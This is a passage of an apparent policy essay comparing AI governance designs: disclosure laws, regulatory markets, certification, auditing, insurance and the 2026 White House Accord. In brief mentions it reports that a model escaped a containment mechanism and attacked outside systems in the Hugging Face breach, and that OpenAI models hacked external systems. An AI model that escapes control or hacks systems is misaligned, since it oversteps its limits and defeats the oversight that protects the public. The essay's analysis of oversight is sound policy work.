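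Supporters of oversight draw the opposite lesson, that officials improvise when Congress has not told them how to handle dangerous models. This explains the treatment of Fable better than it explains the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth was acting as a customer, so a law on the safety of frontier models would probably not have applied to him. Congress would have to change purchasing law instead. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing, a defence bill then before Congress would stop the government from designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. To help a company in Anthropic's position, that protection would have to cover both the 2010 law and the 2018 law.

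The wording of those two laws made a large difference. Lin could enforce the 2010 law because it names an "adversary" and requires the secretary to consider milder measures. The D.C. Circuit majority gave "manipulate" in the other law its broad dictionary meaning, which CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, quotes as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". That reading extended a law against sabotage to a company that openly enforced its own contract. Patel fears similar stretching of terms such as "autonomy risk", and the ruling is an argument against any AI statute that leaves its main terms undefined.

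In the Fable case, a statute with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would have addressed most of Ball's complaint, but only if it also barred officials from using export controls for the same purpose. Hegseth invoked two purchasing laws at once, and one survived in court, which shows how an official can benefit from having a choice of powers. A statute would have helped less with GPT-5.6, because officials can always make a request. It could still make refusing safer by guaranteeing that a company that refused would face only the procedure set out in the law.

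The courts' record is mixed. Judge Lin suspended the 27 February orders within four weeks, 17 days after Anthropic sued. That is fast enough to protect a company's business, but her final ruling took six months. The D.C. Circuit refused interim relief and took more than six months to rule for the government, about as long as the best closed models stay ahead of open ones. No court corrected either of the June restrictions.

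Ball describes June most accurately, although the executive order may not have caused the restrictions. Officials could already control exports before Trump signed it, and they could have asked OpenAI for a favour at any time. But the order described testing as voluntary, and what happened to Fable gave developers a reason to doubt that. Six companies signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments in September, three months after seeing how the government might treat a new model, so it is hard to know how freely they agreed.

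## Designs between central control and no control

Ball complained in June 2026 that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. Several designs would give developers a known procedure without letting one agency judge every model. They differ mainly in who writes the safety requirements and who checks that companies meet them.

### Disclosure laws

Disclosure laws leave most of the responsibility for managing risks to the developer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

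Officials can enforce these laws without knowing which precautions work best, so Hayek's objection has little force against them. The laws also give officials few ways to punish a critic, because they impose duties that a company can meet without anyone's approval. Mingdong He calls such duties "floors".

The weakness of relying on companies' own frameworks is that a company can write a poor one or ignore a good one. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework by up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the duty covers, since those companies earn more than $500 million. California's legislators also removed the independent audits that would have made violations likely to be discovered, so the state depends on employees who come forward and on incidents too serious to hide.

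### Regulators that compete for customers

Another design would require AI companies to pay an outside body to supervise them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this might work. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019.

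Hadfield and Clark think current approaches suffer from two deficits. Legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough, and the private standards bodies they rely on instead don't answer to anyone the public elects. Engineers can decide how to stop a steamboat's boiler from exploding because everyone wants the same result, but what counts as a fair hiring program is a political question because people disagree about it. The main international standard for managing AI leaves this question to each company, which must set its own objectives, such as fairness. The standard also isn't free to read. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for a set of 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

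A regulatory market would divide the work differently:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or charities, after they show that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Every company in the field must buy oversight from one of them, but can switch to another.
4. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

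The private regulators could set requirements, inspect companies and, with the government's authority, collect fines. They would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, since they would all have to deliver the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope the profits would attract investors and engineers to develop better ways to supervise AI. For instance, a regulator of self-driving cars might use software to search each company's driving data for signs of danger.

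Licensing private regulators partly answers the knowledge problem. Engineers who have built AI systems could apply their knowledge by starting or joining a private regulator, and competition between regulators would help to show which methods work. Countries could also license the same regulators without agreeing on goals. A company could then satisfy several governments through one regulator, and each government could still withdraw its licence.

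For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark use the example of biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A public panel of experts would license companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model did not make it much easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. The panel would have considerable discretion because it would also decide what "high confidence" meant. But it would judge testing companies instead of models, which makes it harder for an official to single out one developer.

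Judging those testing companies by their results would be very hard. Suppose there are five frontier developers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year if its tester is careful, or 1 in 100 if its tester is careless. Even if the careless tester oversaw all five, the government would wait an average of about 20 years for the first catastrophe. It would have to judge the testers' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to bring in from outside. The paper acknowledges that the government would need more technical staff of its own.

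They also say that competition between private regulators may fail where only two or three companies develop a type of AI, because each regulator needs several customers and must fear losing them. Five frontier developers might support two regulators. The design better suits AI in driving, banking or hiring, where there are many companies and officials can count accidents, frauds or unfair decisions.

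### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball took much of his 2025 plan from regulatory markets, but made joining voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to write technical standards and audit developers against them once a year. A certified developer would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for injury or damage) over harm caused by a customer's misuse of its model. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It could still face a lawsuit if a model escaped from the developer's own tests and attacked outsiders, as happened at Hugging Face.

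Ball compares AI developers with telephone companies, which do not have to compensate people defrauded by a caller. Intelligence has far more uses than a telephone, so a court could treat almost any misuse as foreseeable. He also doubts that lawsuits produce good safety rules. Most are dismissed or settled, so they set no precedent, and only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims. He disagrees here with libertarians such as Dickinson, who would rely on the courts to develop the law case by case.

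Ball sees the plan as a test of whether private governance works better than the existing liability system, because developers could refuse to join. But their choices would mainly show which system cost them less. The safe harbour would stop people from suing a developer when a customer used its AI model to harm them, yet they would have no say in whether the developer joined.

To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball would have every developer lose its protection from lawsuits if the commission revoked its certifier's licence. The size of this penalty could also make the commission reluctant to use it. If one certifier had certified three of the five frontier developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once.

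The reward for joining also stops growing once the possible harm exceeds what a company is worth, because a developer gains nothing from immunity to claims it could never pay. Ball offers a variant that would limit full protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. This would keep more of the deterrent against large disasters, but Ball warns that fewer companies might join if the protection were weaker.

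California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, offered a similar bargain. Developers certified by private bodies would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injury and property damage. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, supported the bill. It did not pass that year, and SB 53 contains no such bargain. SB 813 would have let the attorney general, a single elected official, designate the certifiers. Ball preferred a commission with members from several sources and no general power to make rules, partly to guard against political interference.

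### Supervising the company instead of the model

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) regulating large developers instead of individual models. For example, the law could cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This approach would avoid compute thresholds, which go out of date as training becomes more efficient. It would also cover what a company does with models it never releases, and it would still make sense if models learned continuously and differed for each user.

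A spending threshold could miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Liberals may also worry about how broad the supervision is. Testing a model for hacking skill is a narrow job, but an inspector who reviews how a company governs itself has reason to ask about almost anything.

Ball built on this approach in his June 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. He wants Congress to adopt the state requirement that developers publish safety frameworks, and certified private auditors to check whether each company follows its framework. Different auditors could specialise in cyberattacks, biological risks and the use of AI to build better AI. The government could make certification compulsory, reward it with a safe harbour, or buy only from certified companies. Ball expects that large customers and insurers would avoid uncertified developers even without a legal requirement.

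He prefers private auditors because they could pay more than the government, buy computing power quickly and experiment with continuous audits by AI. Foreign governments might also trust them more than they would an American agency. CAISI's troubles in 2026 support his case. Senior officials dismissed its new head within days of his hiring, and its remaining staff were reportedly under stop-work orders for much of the period after Mythos appeared.

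Ball himself raises the objection that the auditors would only check promises the companies had written. In his 2025 plan, the private bodies wrote the standards. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are best placed to try, and that auditors working inside them would soon learn enough to improve on the results. This is a reasonable case for starting with the companies' own frameworks. But a developer that promised two months of testing and did six weeks would fail its audit, while one that promised a week and did a week would pass. Companies would therefore have a reason to promise less unless the law set a minimum. Ball also disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, one of the companies the auditors would check.

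His plan alone would not have prevented the June restrictions, because it does not require officials to accept an auditor's judgement. Ball notes that developers recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market, so even a short restriction can be very expensive.

Congress has shown some interest. Ball described a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, as very close to what he had in mind. In August, an article in Fortune (2026) made a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, arguing that the bill would create a market for independent verification and that experts, who now work mostly inside AI companies, would begin to move into it.

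### How private checkers have failed

Hadfield and Clark cite two disasters in which governments relied on private checkers. One was the 2008 financial crisis. In the years before it, banks sold securities backed by home loans. They paid credit-rating agencies to rate these securities for safety, and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. Many pension funds and banks could hold only highly rated securities, so the ratings had nearly the force of law. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that agencies later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006.

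Hadfield and Clark emphasise that the law deliberately shielded the credit rating agencies from liability for their mistakes and that no government body formally oversaw them. A regulatory market would correct the lack of oversight, but the private regulators' income would still come from companies that can take their business elsewhere. More competition might make this problem worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third large agency, Fitch, in the market for corporate bond ratings. As Fitch's share rose, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less useful for predicting default.

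Anthropic has suggested that the government assign some evaluators at random, which would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. Random assignment would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark expect to drive innovation. For frontier models, the tradeoff is probably worthwhile, because the market is too small for competition to work well anyway.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company's own employees check its aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration had authorised Boeing employees to certify parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. New software on the 737 MAX could push the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor, and did so before two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. According to Hadfield and Clark, the agency's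 oversight was badly underfunded, and government inspectors had said so repeatedly before the crashes. Independent auditors would avoid the conflict of interest that Boeing's employees had, but the government would still have to fund the staff who supervise them.

METR has no financial stake in selling frontier models, and in 2026 it criticised Anthropic openly, but it depended on the company for evidence and for permission to publish. Besides the redactions that Akintola pointed out, the public version of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues left out examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

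*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. METR saw some of that information but could not show it to readers. A law could guarantee auditors access and require them to send a full report to the government, with a public version that says what kind of evidence it leaves out. The paper also proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" showing what each kind of audit can and cannot establish. Without such a scale, a company could present a quick document review as a thorough inspection.

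Private oversight thus needs legal rights of access, limits on a company's freedom to choose its auditor, and a competent public body to supervise the auditors. A scheme with all of these would have many of an agency's drawbacks. Unlike an agency, however, it would not let the same official investigate a company and decide its case, a difference that matters to liberals.

### Mandatory insurance

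Insurers lose money when their customers cause harm, so they have a stronger reason than most auditors to be strict. A law could require every frontier developer to hold an insurance policy of a certain size. The insurer would inspect the company and charge less if it took good precautions. Some of the groundwork exists. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the start-up AIUC released a standard for AI safety audits in 2025, with advice from several AI companies and more than 250 executives at large corporations.

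Compulsory insurance would change the behaviour of small developers most. For example, a start-up worth $2 billion whose model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm would itself have an expected loss of only $20 million. If the law made it buy $20 billion of cover, the insurer's expected loss would be $200 million. An insurer that charged for this risk, and charged less for a safer model, would give the start-up a reason to spend about ten times as much on prevention. But $200 million is still only 2% of the $10 billion of expected harm. The requirement would add almost nothing to the incentives of a developer worth $800 billion, which could already pay a $20 billion claim.

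Insurers may also refuse to sell coverage. Ball recalls that uncertainty about lawsuits caused a panic in the American insurance market by the 1980s. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, and some local governments, could not afford insurance or could not find any. If insurance were compulsory, a developer that no insurer would accept could not operate, so insurers would have the power of a licensing agency without its duty to give reasons or face appeals.

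Nuclear power offers a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators buy private insurance for each site and must share the cost of any larger accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in its rivals' safety. After Three Mile Island, the operators also founded an institute that inspects every plant, and insurers consider its ratings. This is one of the more encouraging precedents for private oversight, but it is backed by a federal regulator that can close plants. If damages exceeded the $16 billion limit, victims would depend on Congress for further compensation.

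### The White House commitments of autumn 2026

The Trump administration chose an entirely voluntary design. On 29 September 2026, after meeting AI executives, the president published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general.

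Other accounts describe a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is almost certainly the same document as the Accord. Duball says the Joint Commitment came from the same meeting, involved the same six companies and had a matching four-point plan. Both he and Deutscher, who writes about the Accord, quote the phrase "robust internal controls".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of protection that companies should establish:

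- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from both sets of auditors.

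The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text says that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties or penalties.

Two signatories, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, called the Accord "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled. Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judged the Accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions open. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

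The Accord spares companies the delay and expense of a licence, and it gives officials no new power to abuse. But it doesn't specify most of the things that made earlier private checkers succeed or fail, such as who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see. By December the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, so evidence of how they handle these choices should appear soon.

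Events at OpenAI suggest that internal controls need outside support. The company had disclosed in August that the model behind the Hugging Face breach got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can find a fault and still fail to persuade its managers. The board committee might help, but only if its members are willing to overrule the company's executives.

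The plan for regular meetings also carries a legal risk. On 18 September, eleven days before the signing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Such a claim needs evidence of an agreement, and courts do not infer one just because rivals say similar things in public. But companies that meet to set safety standards could easily end up discussing how long to delay a release, and a delay gives customers less choice.

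Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) in *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Ball had anticipated the antitrust problem in 2025, arguing that companies need a government or private intermediary for sharing safety information. A legal requirement to take a precaution would reduce the antitrust risk further, since each company would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with its rivals. Libertarians who prefer voluntary cooperation to regulation therefore have reason to want some government involvement, if only to clarify which kinds of cooperation are lawful.

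The table compares the designs. Its last column gives the most likely supporters, though people in each camp disagree.

| Design | Who decides | Official discretion | Main way it could fail | Who is likely to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | The developer, within reporting duties set by law | Low | Nobody checks what companies publish | Many classical liberals; safety advocates as a minimum |
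| Regulatory markets | Private regulators, pursuing outcomes the government sets | Medium, mostly over licences | Too few customers, and too few disasters to measure results by | Classical liberals who accept some compulsion; some safety advocates |
| Ball's 2025 plan and SB 813 | Private certifiers, for developers that opt in | Low to medium | Lenient certifiers, and victims who cannot sue | Classical liberals and many developers |
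| Certified auditors for large developers (Ball, 2026) | The developer writes the framework and an auditor checks it | Low to medium | Companies promise too little | Classical liberals and developers; safety advocates as a first step |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurers, above a minimum set by law | Low | Insurers cannot price the risk, or refuse to cover it | Libertarians who favour liability, if they accept the mandate; some safety advocates |
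| White House Accord | The developer and its board, with an outside auditor | None in law, though officials can apply informal pressure | Companies break their promises without penalty | Many libertarians; safety advocates only as a start |
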